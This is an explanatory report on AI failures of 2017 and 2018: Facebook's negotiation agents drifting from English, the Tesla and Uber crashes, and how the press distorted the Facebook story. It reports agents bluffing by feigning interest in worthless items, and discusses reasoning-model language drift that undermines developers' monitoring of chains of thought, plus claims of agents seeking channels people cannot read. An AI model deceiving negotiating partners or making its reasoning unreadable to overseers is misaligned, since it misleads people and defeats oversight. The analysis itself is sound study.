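# Reported AI failures of 2017 and 2018: the Facebook negotiation agents, the Tesla Autopilot crashes, and what they show about reliability

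## What kinds of AI system were failing in 2017 and 2018?

The best-known AI failures of 2017 and 2018 happened in a Facebook research laboratory and on public roads in the United States. At Facebook, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained programs to bargain with each other in English. They found that when both programs in a pair kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. The experiment harmed nobody. In March 2018, two people died in separate crashes within a week. An Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in Mountain View, California, when the car hit a highway barrier while Autopilot was steering. An earlier Autopilot crash, near Williston, Florida, had killed a driver in May 2016, and the official report on it appeared in September 2017.

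These cases have little in common beyond the label "AI". Facebook's negotiation agents learned from dialogues and scores, and their problems came from what the scores didn't measure. The Tesla Autopilot crashes stemmed partly from the software and partly from the interaction between the car and the driver who was supposed to monitor it.

### How the bargaining programs learned

The Facebook programs played a game in which two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and exchange messages to divide them. Each player has a private list of what each item is worth, and the whole set is always worth 10 points. If the players report different divisions at the end, both get nothing. Suppose the items are one book, two hats and three balls. One player values the book at 4 points, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. The other values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and the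 hats at nothing. The first player can take the hats and the second the balls, so they bargain over the book. Whoever gets it ends with 10 points, and the other player with 6.

One way to teach a program this game is supervised learning, which means training it to imitate examples. Lewis and colleagues paid people online to play and collected 5,808 of their dialogues. The program takes in a player's values and the conversation so far, and computes a probability for every word that might come next. Training adjusts the program to make the word the human player wrote more probable. After enough repetition, it writes much as people write. The points a player scored don't affect this training, so a player who gave the book away at the first request is as good an example to copy as one who held out for it.

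In reinforcement learning, the program plays a whole game, producing its own messages, and training then makes its choices more or less probable according to the final score, called the reward. In the Facebook version, the adjustment depends on the score minus the average score so far. If the average is 7, a game that ends with the book in hand gives 10 − 7 = +3, and every word the program wrote in that game becomes somewhat more probable. Losing the book gives 6 − 7 = −1, which makes the words slightly less probable, and a failed deal gives 0 − 7 = −7. Later words are adjusted more, because each step back from the end multiplies the adjustment by 0.95. A word twenty steps before the last one gets a little over a third of the last word's adjustment. The calculation ignores grammar and meaning, so if an odd string of words happens to precede a good score, training makes that string more likely.

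Training an agent (a program that acts toward a goal, here by sending messages) takes many games, and playing them against people is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore used self-play, in which the agent trains by interacting with another copy or version of itself. They ran 4,086 such conversations. The drawback is that the two programs can score well even if no human can understand their messages.

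### Who is driving?

The usual scale for describing how a car and its driver divide the work of driving runs from Level 0 to Level 5. It comes from the standards body SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. The level names below come from ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and the descriptions of duties summarize a chart by SAE International (2021).

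| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over on request |
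| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | Does not have to take over |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives under all conditions | Does not have to take over |

SAE's levels of driving automation are not evenly spaced, although their numbering suggests they are. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), from when the scale was first issued, placed a key distinction between Levels 2 and 3. Up to and including Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

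A Level 2 system therefore does not have to detect every hazard. Its makers may know that it cannot handle some hazards, such as a truck crossing the road ahead, and count on the driver to brake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, examined the Williston crash. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), describes the Level 2 technology of the day as unable to respond reliably to crossing traffic.

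A Level 4 system cannot rely on a driver to handle what it misses. Its engineers define an operational design domain, which is the set of road types, places, weather, speeds and light conditions they built it for. The system is responsible for all of the driving inside that domain and should not operate outside it. A Level 4 car that misses a crossing truck within its domain has therefore failed at its task, while a Level 2 car that misses one may be doing all that its designers intended. If the Level 2 driver misses the truck too, the failure belongs to both car and driver.

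Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, combining lane-keeping with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Uber's test vehicle, a Volvo sport utility vehicle with Uber's own sensors and computers, is harder to classify. On its premapped routes, the software did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the system as intended to be Level 4. But the software was unfinished, so a safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over when it failed. Much like a driver using Autopilot, the operator had to watch the road while the software drove and act in the rare moment when it went wrong.

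Even specialists used terms inconsistently. In its Williston report, the NTSB called the Tesla's equipment a "Level 2 automated driving system". Two years later, in the Tempe report, it used the clearer convention of reserving "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5 and calling anything lower driver assistance. It also warned that brand names such as Autopilot, ProPilot and Pilot Assist can confuse the public, and that "self-driving" was the wrong word for any production car then on American roads. As of April 2026, cars sold to consumers still offered no more than partial automation, according to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*.

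### Why people stop watching

Both Autopilot and Uber's test program relied on a human supervisor, and people are poor at supervising machines that seldom fail. Their attention declines when the machine nearly always works, which researchers call automation complacency. The literature that the NTSB reviewed after the Tempe crash found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is milder when the task is simple. It gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because people detect failures less often in a system that has few of them. A driver who has not had to correct the steering for a month seems to have less reason to watch than one who corrects it every few minutes. Investigators saw complacency in Uber's operator in Tempe and, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating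 With Partial Driving Automation*, in the Tesla driver who died in Mountain View.

The aviation industry had faced the same problem earlier. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report on the Williston crash, board member Christopher Hart wrote that the industry at first automated things because it could. It learned from experience that automation does not necessarily make pilot and machine work better together, and began to design for their combined performance. Hart thought the Williston crash showed what can happen when carmakers don't design for how driver and machine perform together.

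### Prototype, test vehicle, product

Uber was still testing its system, with a trained employee as the operator, while Tesla had already sold Autopilot to the customers who drove with it. A failure during testing means something different from a failure in a product on sale.

The Facebook programs were a research prototype, built to find something out. When their messages drifted away from ordinary English, the researchers found that updating both programs caused the drift, so they held one fixed. The drift presumably wasted some computing time, and the researchers reported it as a finding in a paper.

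Uber's vehicle was still being tested, and developers expect a system under test to fail. The NTSB wrote of its "limitations and expectations of failure" and argued that the danger to the public depended on the safeguards around the software. A death during testing is therefore evidence of both how far the software had developed and how well the company protected other people from software it knew was unfinished. Most of the NTSB's criticism of Uber concerned those protections.

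Autopilot was a product in use, and its buyers had not signed up to look for faults. A design weakness in one car is likely to exist in every other car with the same equipment, so a single crash can indicate a risk across a whole fleet. This is why regulators have powers over products that they don't need over laboratory experiments.

California requires separate permits for testing automated driving systems with an operator in the vehicle, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. A company that tests with an operator may not charge passengers a fare, and must report its crashes and, once a year, how often the operator or the system ended automated driving. The NTSB noted that by January 28, 2019, the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, one for testing without an operator, and none for deployment. Autopilot, a less ambitious driver-assistance system,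 was already on sale, and ordinary drivers were supervising it.

### Reliability is a rate

However thoroughly investigators explain a crash, the explanation does not tell anyone how reliable the system was. Reliability is how often a system does its task without failing, under stated conditions and per stated amount of use. To measure it one needs a failure rate:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure

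Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have happened. It is usually measured in miles or trips for cars, and would be measured in dialogues for a bargaining program. A system with two crashes in 100,000 miles has a crash rate a thousand times higher than one with two crashes in 100 million miles, but the news stories about their crashes could be identical.

News stories supply incidents, meaning reported events in which an AI system failed, did harm or nearly did harm. Incidents are the numerator of a failure rate, and even that count may be too low. The NTSB found, for example, that Ford had no mechanism for learning of two crashes of its own cars, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that met the federal criteria for reporting. The denominator was the bigger gap in 2017. After the Williston crash, the NTSB concluded that nobody could determine the safety effects of driver-assistance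 systems without reliable figures for the miles people drove with them. It recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, require manufacturers to report those miles along with their crashes. Driving conditions matter too, because a system's record over a million miles on divided highways in daylight is weak evidence of how it will perform on city streets at night.

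When a person supervises a car's software, the reliability of the car and supervisor together can improve much more slowly than the reliability of the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software fails once every 100 miles and the supervisor catches 99 of every 100 failures. One failure then gets through every 10,000 miles. Now suppose engineers make the software a hundred times more reliable, so that it fails once every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor has almost nothing to do and catches only 9 of every 10 failures. One failure then gets through every 100,000 miles, which is only a tenfold improvement. If the supervisor stopped watching altogether, one failure would get through every 10,000 miles, the same as at the start.

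### Who investigates

The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent the next one. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that the agency is not a regulator and cannot require anyone to act on its recommendations. Historically, about 82 percent of them have still led to improvements that the Board accepts. For recommendations closed in 2024, the figure was 77 percent, excluding those that had lapsed or been replaced, according to the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, in *Written Testimony on NTSB Preliminary Report*.

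The NTSB's crash reports are the best evidence on the Tesla and Uber cases, but they have limits. Manufacturers can take part in the fact-finding, though NTSB staff do the analysis behind the conclusions. The Board also sometimes depends on a company for data. For example, only Tesla could retrieve what the car in Williston had recorded. The Board investigates every civil aviation accident but only selected highway crashes, so adding up its highway reports would not show how often such crashes occur.

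Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can set safety standards for vehicles and require a recall when a vehicle violates a standard or has a safety defect. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* defines a safety defect, roughly, as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Manufacturers begin most recalls themselves, but a manufacturer can challenge a recall order in federal court, where NHTSA has to prove that the defect exists and is related to safety. NHTSA staff account for exposure early in their work by weighing complaints against the number of vehicles built and their years on the road. As of the 2019 Tempe report, NHTSA had no safety standards for automated driving systems. That left the states, which traditionally regulate drivers, to write rules for testing, and some, including Arizona, wrote very few.

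NHTSA and the NTSB ask different questions, so their findings about the same crash can seem to contradict each other. NHTSA closed its inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 after finding no defect in Autopilot's design or performance. In September, the NTSB named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because it had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. The findings are compatible if read narrowly, because Autopilot worked as Tesla had designed it, but that design allowed a driver to stop paying attention.

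The Facebook experiment falls outside the remit of both agencies. For that case the main technical record is the paper the researchers published themselves.

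## Why did Facebook's negotiation agents stop using normal English?

The agents drifted from normal English partly because their reward depended on the deal they reached, not on the words they used. In the runs that went wrong, both agents were also learning at once, so each could adjust to the other's odd phrasing and still score well. Lewis and colleagues mentioned the drift in one sentence of their paper and did not measure how far or how fast it went, so much of the explanation has to come from the training method and later experiments.

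### What the reward counted

The negotiation agent was a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. At the end of a game, a separate part of the network read the whole conversation and output who got what. The network used the same parameters (its adjustable numbers) to read and write messages, so training that changed how an agent wrote could also change how it read.

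Imitating the human dialogues gave the agent fluent English, much of it secondhand. When it played a copy of itself, 76 percent of its messages already appeared in the training data. But it bargained poorly. It compromised too easily, and the people who played against it averaged 5.8 points to its 4.7. Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. In symbols, the credit for each word it wrote was

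R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, T is the length of the dialogue, r is the number of points the agent earned, μ is its average score so far and γ is the discount of 0.95 per step.

The formula uses a word's position but not the word itself, so replacing it with any other word leaves the credit unchanged if the deal stays the same. The formula doesn't penalize length either, so an agent can repeat itself without lowering its score. English can affect the score only indirectly, through r, because two agents that misunderstand each other will report different divisions and both get zero. English therefore helps an agent only if the other agent needs it to understand the message.

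### A private code at no cost

In one outcome of the game from the previous section, the first agent gets the book and both hats for 10 points, against an average of 7. It might usually ask for them by writing "I want the book and both hats". But the network picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it occasionally writes something odd, such as "book hats hats me me". The partner can still work out the division, and the deal goes through. Ignoring the discount, each word of the odd message gets a credit of +3, the same as each word of the English sentence would have received.

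If the odd phrase happens to come up a few more times in successful games, it becomes more probable and so comes up even more often. The partner's parameters are changing too, and each successful game makes it better at interpreting the phrase. The phrase could later shrink to "me me", as long as each change is small enough for the partner to adapt to.

| First agent's message | Partner | Points | Points minus average |
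|---|---|---|---|
| English | Fixed or still learning | 10 | +3 |
| Private code | Still learning, and now reads the code | 10 | +3 |
| Private code | Fixed after imitating people, and misreads the code | 0 | −7 |

An agent earns less reward for using the code than for using English if its partner stays fixed, but the two earn the same if the partner keeps learning. Snopes's fact-check of the story quoted Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, as saying, "There was no reward to sticking to English language".

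### Did the messages mean anything?

The best-known sample comes from an Atlantic article by Adrienne LaFrance, which Nextgov republished as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). An agent labelled Bob wrote "i can i i everything else", and the other, Alice, wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal.

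Batra suggested that an agent might write "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. His example was hypothetical, and it fits the published lines badly. Alice's messages repeat "to me" seven or eight times, while the games described in the paper had only five to seven items in total. The number of repeats also hardly changes when her message switches from "zero" to "a ball", so if the repetition stood for a quantity, it wasn't a simple count of the balls.

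Nobody seems to have published a decoding of the agents' exchanges. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that the agents had a simple language "in some sense". A linguist's Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to*, said there was too little information to tell whether it had anything like the structure of a human language. The post also compared the agents' strings with what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense, which suggests that the network may have fallen into a loop. "Balls" and "everything else" may have been enough to settle some deals, and the other words may have been padding.

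*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) shows how one could test whether such messages carry information. Capone trained two small networks to cooperate. The "speaker" saw worked examples of a rule for transforming a grid and sent eight initially meaningless symbols. The "executor" had to apply the rule to a new grid, seeing only that grid and the symbols. Capone then replaced the speaker's message with one from another episode. When the speaker had learned from reward alone, this lowered the executor's accuracy on individual grid cells from 0.81 to 0.36, so the messages did carry information about the rule.

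In other runs the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever rule it saw. Once the messages carried no information, the executor learned to ignore them, so changing the message could no longer earn a reward. Alice's almost unchanging lines would fit this kind of collapse about as well as they fit a code. Swapping her messages between games and counting the failed deals would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

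### Keeping the agents in English

Lewis and colleagues used a fixed partner, the model that had learned to imitate people. According to Facebook's announcement, the agents "developed their own language for negotiating" when both of them learned. The researchers also made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Each supervised update made human wording more probable again, regardless of the score.

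These changes, which later headlines described as a shutdown, mostly worked. One measure of drift is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. Lower perplexity on human messages means a closer match to how people write. Perplexity was 5.47 for the imitation model and 5.86 after reinforcement learning, a rise of about 7 percent. That rise may overstate the drift from normal English, since the researchers pointed out that a model can also differ from people by making other bargaining choices in good English. They read the new sentences their model had produced and found nearly all of them fluent. The paper reports no runs with only one of the remedies, so it doesn't show which helped more.

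### Good scores against the wrong partner

Keeping the partner fixed kept the agent's English readable, but it also meant the agent was learning to beat a program that imitated people. The researchers' second method for improving the bargaining, called rollouts, relied on the same kind of simulation. The network drafts ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the game five times for each, writing both sides of the conversation, and sends the candidate with the best average result. Rollouts change which message the network sends without changing the network itself.

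Lewis and colleagues then tested four versions on people recruited online, few of whom seemed to realize that they were bargaining with a machine.

| Version | Agent's average score | Human's average score | Games ending in a deal | Agent's average when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
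| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The combined version was the only one to outscore its human opponents. It averaged 8.0 points when it made a deal, but 43 percent of its games against people ended without one, so its overall average was slightly below that of the imitation model it was meant to improve on. Against the simulated partner it had done far better, winning by 8.3 to 4.2 and reaching agreement in 94.4 percent of games. Its human opponents also did badly. Two people playing each other earned about 12 points between them, a person and the imitation model earned 10.5, and a person and the combined version earned 8.8. Facebook's announcement said that the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome", which is hard to reconcile with how often it failed to reach a deal with people.

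The main cause was the agents' habit of rephrasing the same demand turn after turn. This worked in training, where the simulated partner tended to give in, but people often walked away, even though that left them with zero points. The agents also had a habit of opening with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counteroffer. The researchers guessed that such phrases usually came just before the end of the human dialogues, so the network's simulations predicted that an offer beginning that way would be accepted.

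The agents also feigned interest in items that were worthless to them. In one game, the agent's two hats were worth 5 points each and everything else was worth nothing. It offered the person the only ball and asked for everything else, including four books. The person refused. The agent then asked for just the hats, as if compromising, and finished with all 10 points to the person's 6.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive", and noted that deceit requires forming a view of what the other side believes. The example doesn't establish that the agents formed such a view. Rollouts compare simulated scores, and a large opening demand could score best even if the network represented nobody's beliefs. The paper mentions numerous such cases but gives no count. The score had no term for honesty or for English. The researchers noticed the loss of English early and corrected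 it, but the agents they tested on people were still stubborn and still bluffed.

### Remedies after 2017

By 2019 researchers were calling the problem language drift and working on it. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) treated translation as a communication game and found that agents could drift even after learning to write natural language. They tried favoring sentences that a language model considered probable, to preserve grammar, and tying words to pictures, to preserve meaning. Agents communicated best with both constraints. The second is necessary because agents can write perfect English in which the words have changed meaning, such as using "hat" for a ball.

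Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, sorted drift into types and proposed automatic measures for them. For grammar they used the probability that an independent language model gives to the message. Agents that had learned to caption images, and then trained on reward alone, produced no grammatical sentences at all. One remedy they tested was a penalty on divergence from the original model:

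objective = reward − β × divergence from the original model

The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. In the hats-and-balls example, English and the private code earn the same reward, so even a small β is enough to favor English. If the code earned more, favoring English would take a larger β and mean a lower reward. The penalty also doesn't guarantee accuracy. One caption produced with it, "mike is sitting on the tent", is grammatical but has the wrong preposition.

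Lu, Singhal and colleagues used a different method in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). They copied the agent to make a "teacher", trained the teacher on the task for a while, and had the original agent imitate the teacher's messages. Then they repeated the cycle with a new teacher copied from the updated agent. The method reduced drift and improved task performance in a toy game and a translation game, without an outside model of grammar. The penalty is still used with large language models, and *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists it as a remedy alongside training only some layers of the network.

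### Reasoning that nobody has to read

Large language models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which in its simplest form gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without scoring the working. The same network writes the working and then reads it to produce the answer, so the writer and the reader change together, as they did in the Facebook runs where both agents kept learning. A drift away from normal English would matter more here than in a bargaining game, because developers read the working to catch models that are misbehaving.

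Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this on a mathematical footing. They defined the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

where P gives the probabilities of what a human would write in response to x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another. The drift is large when the model gives very low probability to things people would write.

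They proved that training on final answers alone does not limit this drift. Suppose the starting model is blended with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning available and then gives the most likely answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls below its starting level, but the drift grows without bound. Supervised training does limit the drift, because the model must keep predicting a fixed set of examples at least as well as it did at the start.

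Under a further theorem, any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach, but this drift can occur while the working stays in plain English throughout. A model earns the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one answer per question, and the drift is then infinite by definition because a human might have written some other answer. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that on a problem people get wrong, human-style working followed by a correct answer would mean that the working had lost its usual meaning. That is a fair point about some problems, but it doesn't show that readable reasoning has to reduce performance in general, and they have not yet tested the theorem by experiment.

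To test when drift happens in practice, they trained each of three small models on school mathematics problems by supervised learning and, separately, by reinforcement learning, with five runs of each method. They cut the working off at various points and asked other small models to guess the answer it was heading for. For Llama and Gemma, which could barely do the problems beforehand, the working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised learning, even when they compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve about 61 percent of the problems by a generous count, there was almost no difference. The Llama and Gemma runs had also drifted in different directions, since models from separate reinforcement learning runs were worse at following each other's working than models from separate supervised runs.

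This fits the idea that drift comes with learning something new, and that a model mostly keeps its old style when training only brings out an ability it already had. But three models and one set of problems are weak evidence. The comparison is also between two kinds of training, not between the same models before and after training, so part of the gap may come from supervised models copying clear worked solutions.

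Evidence from larger models is less clear. Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, who reported that its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance somewhat. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 paper by Jose, who found stretches of apparent nonsense in the written reasoning of several models. Removing these stretches considerably reduced performance, which suggests that they had some function.

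A model can also write strange text without inventing a new code. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *the unintelligibility is ours*, concludes that the model DeepSeek V3.2 was imitating hurried human notes when it wrote clipped text while working through logic puzzles. An efficient shorthand should use fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model's abbreviation "Dg", for example, is two tokens, while "Dog" is one. Some of the model's stray Chinese also had the kind of spelling mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound.

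Commenters on the essay objected that this doesn't cover OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One who had worked on a study of o3's reasoning argued that the repeated junk words came mainly from later safety training, but that words had already shifted in meaning during reinforcement learning. Another replied that no other company's models looked nearly as odd. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because companies rarely disclose whether they also trained their models to keep their reasoning readable. A model with clear reasoning may never have drifted, or its developer may have corrected the drift, as Facebook did.

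Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that such gains, which others had reported early in training, depended heavily on the data, and that varied tasks and instruction-following examples were critical. Improving the reasoning did not by itself make it more transparent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure that a model's answer depends on its written working, or that another model can get from that working to the same answer.

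Some evidence suggests that the problem grows with ability. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models partial working from 12 reasoning models, 84,000 pieces in all, and measured how much it helped them finish the task. Working from the highest-scoring models helped least. This may be because those models skip steps, rather than because their language drifted as the Facebook agents' did. An expert's notes can be hard for a beginner to use for the same reason, even when every word has its normal meaning.

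The same ambiguity applies to "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Claude and other coding agents. In their paper, Sullivan and Koller count "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge, as an example of language drift. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a Claudish translator, described Claudish in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* as existing technical vocabulary in unusually dense combinations. Deng says readers can learn it and has started using some of the phrases too.

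### When agents write to each other

Agents can now develop hard-to-read messages without any training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o describe an image so that another copy could pick it out of ten. When they told the sender to invent a concise language, its descriptions of flags, about ten characters long, led to the right image 89 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for ordinary English of similar length. A receiver that hadn't been told about the invented language scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 lower on pictures of geometric shapes. This code had an advantage over English, unlike the free code in the hats-and-balls example, and the researchers had asked for it. The result shows that such models can invent a code on request,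 but it is little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

Training pairs of language models with rewards can instead make their messages uninformative. In a small pilot, Capone had two copies of a Qwen model play the rule-passing game. With the task reward alone, the messages became uninformative in all eight runs. Adding a reward for messages that depended on what the speaker had seen produced an informative code in seven of the eight versions tested. The added reward helps the messages inform the partner model, but it doesn't make them readable to people.

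Some developers are dropping human language on purpose. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes systems in which agents pass each other internal numerical states instead of text, because this carries far more information per second. Nobody else can follow the exchange, though. Freezing a partner or penalizing unusual wording can't help here because the agents aren't exchanging words.

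*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing whether agents use a term the same way. Both agents apply the term to the same events, and they may rely on it only if they agree closely enough. They repeat the test later in case the meaning has changed. The method cut disagreements by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent with fine-tuned language models.

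## How accurate were the public reports of AI failures?

At the end of July 2017, news outlets in Britain, the United States, India and Australia reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system because it had invented its own language. Facebook's researchers had stopped some training runs and changed their method before the company announced the work in June, but the project continued. Journalists introduced the false parts of the story later, as they rewrote one another's articles.

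### How the Facebook story grew

Facebook announced the negotiation agents in a blog post on June 14. The post mentioned the agents' drift from human language only in passing, to explain why the researchers held one of the two agents fixed. Within two days, Adrienne LaFrance had written an article about that remark in The Atlantic, calling it a "buried line" that offered "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". The Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) relayed this on June 16.

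LaFrance's second article, on June 20, added the long transcript of Bob and Alice and the spokesperson's statement that such exchanges sometimes ended in a deal. She also asked a linguist, Mark Liberman, whether the messages counted as a language. Readers could now judge the transcript for themselves, and many later articles reprinted lines from it.

Liberman posted his full answers on Language Log the same day. He accepted the word "language", since people already use it for machine code, but he doubted that the agents had anything like a new human language. He cited the lack of evidence for the right structure and the fact that their system existed only as text, while human languages are primarily spoken or gestured. He called the system "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and was willing to bet a substantial sum that nothing directly descended from it would be around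 in ten years. "Accident" seems fair, but "PR stunt" seems less so, given how little attention Facebook had drawn to the drift.

On July 14, Fast Company's design site, Co.Design, ran an article by Mark Wilson that asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. Wilson quoted Batra and Lewis on both the cause (no reward for sticking to English) and the reason for the change (the researchers wanted agents that could talk to people). But in the passage that Snopes reprinted, he wrongly blamed a programming mistake and called the two agents a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. Two days later, Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017) opened its summary with Wilson's line "Then they stopped it." That was true of the training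 runs, but a reader could easily take it to mean the whole project.

Between those two articles, on July 15, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, urged a meeting of US governors to regulate AI quickly. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported the speech, which was about AI in general. On July 24 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called doomsday talk of this kind "pretty irresponsible", and the next day Musk replied that Zuckerberg's knowledge of the subject was limited. A strange result from Facebook's laboratory then seemed relevant to the quarrel. The researchers had dealt with the drift at least 40 days before the quarrel, but the Indian news agency IANS reported that the incident had happened a few days after it.

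BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story reached Indian readers. Most outlets there took it from IANS, which cited a July 30 article in Tech Times. That article linked to a July 29 article on Inquisitr, which had taken the conversation from Co.Design and compared it to Skynet, the murderous AI in the Terminator films. According to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph ran similar stories in Britain that all went back to the June blog post.

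Many outlets replaced the researchers' reason for the change with a more exciting one. Quartz quoted a headline from the site BGR: "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Australian program Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Gizmodo found a British tabloid quoting a robotics professor who said similar technology in military robots "could be lethal".

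### Corrections with errors of their own

Batra replied in a Facebook post, dated July 31 by BOOM and August 1 by Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017). He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI, and that if it were, every researcher who stops a job on a machine would be shutting down AI. Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still going. A Facebook spokesperson told Rash, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* (2017), that the researchers had not set out to study the invented language and that the system was experimental, not production software.

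The Facebook researchers had a reputation to protect, but the company's June 2017 blog post supports their account. It described the agents' drift away from ordinary English, and the fix, weeks before anyone claimed that the researchers had panicked.

| Claim in the press | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The agents stopped using normal English | True | The paper and the published transcript |
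| Researchers stopped some runs | True | Lewis's statement |
| They changed the training | True | The paper and the June blog post |
| Facebook closed the project | False | Lewis's statement |
| The researchers panicked | False | Lewis's statement, and the matter-of-fact June post |
| It happened in late July | False | The June post already described the remedy |
| The agents had a language only they understood | Unproven | Nobody seems to have published a decoding |

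The phrase "shut down" is the hardest to judge. Wilson told BOOM that, as he understood it, the team had reprogrammed the agents. He was unsure whether that meant shutting them down for a moment, but said it "probably" did.

The corrections countered the panic but often introduced new mistakes. The Register reported that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug. Rash wrote that the agents earned points for efficiency, although the reward counted only the value of the deal. Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange". As late as 2026, Kahn translated one of Bob's lines as "I'll have three, and you have everything else" in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. An efficient shorthand is a more sensible explanation of the agents' language than a robot conspiracy, but there is little evidence that they used one.

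Corrections also failed to replace the original story. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) has a note at the bottom explaining that the researchers were not afraid of the results, but the headline still reports a shutdown. IANS covered Batra's complaint on August 2 but repeated the shutdown claim in the same article. TechRepublic still repeated it in a list of the year's AI blunders that includes events from November.

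Kahn's article was about a similar scare in early 2026. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to be asking for channels that people couldn't read. A researcher who looked into the three most viral screenshots linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the post in the third did not exist. Batra told Kahn it felt like watching "that same movie play out over and over again". He added that the models behind the agents had probably trained on the coverage of his 2017 experiment.

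### Twenty failures in two lists

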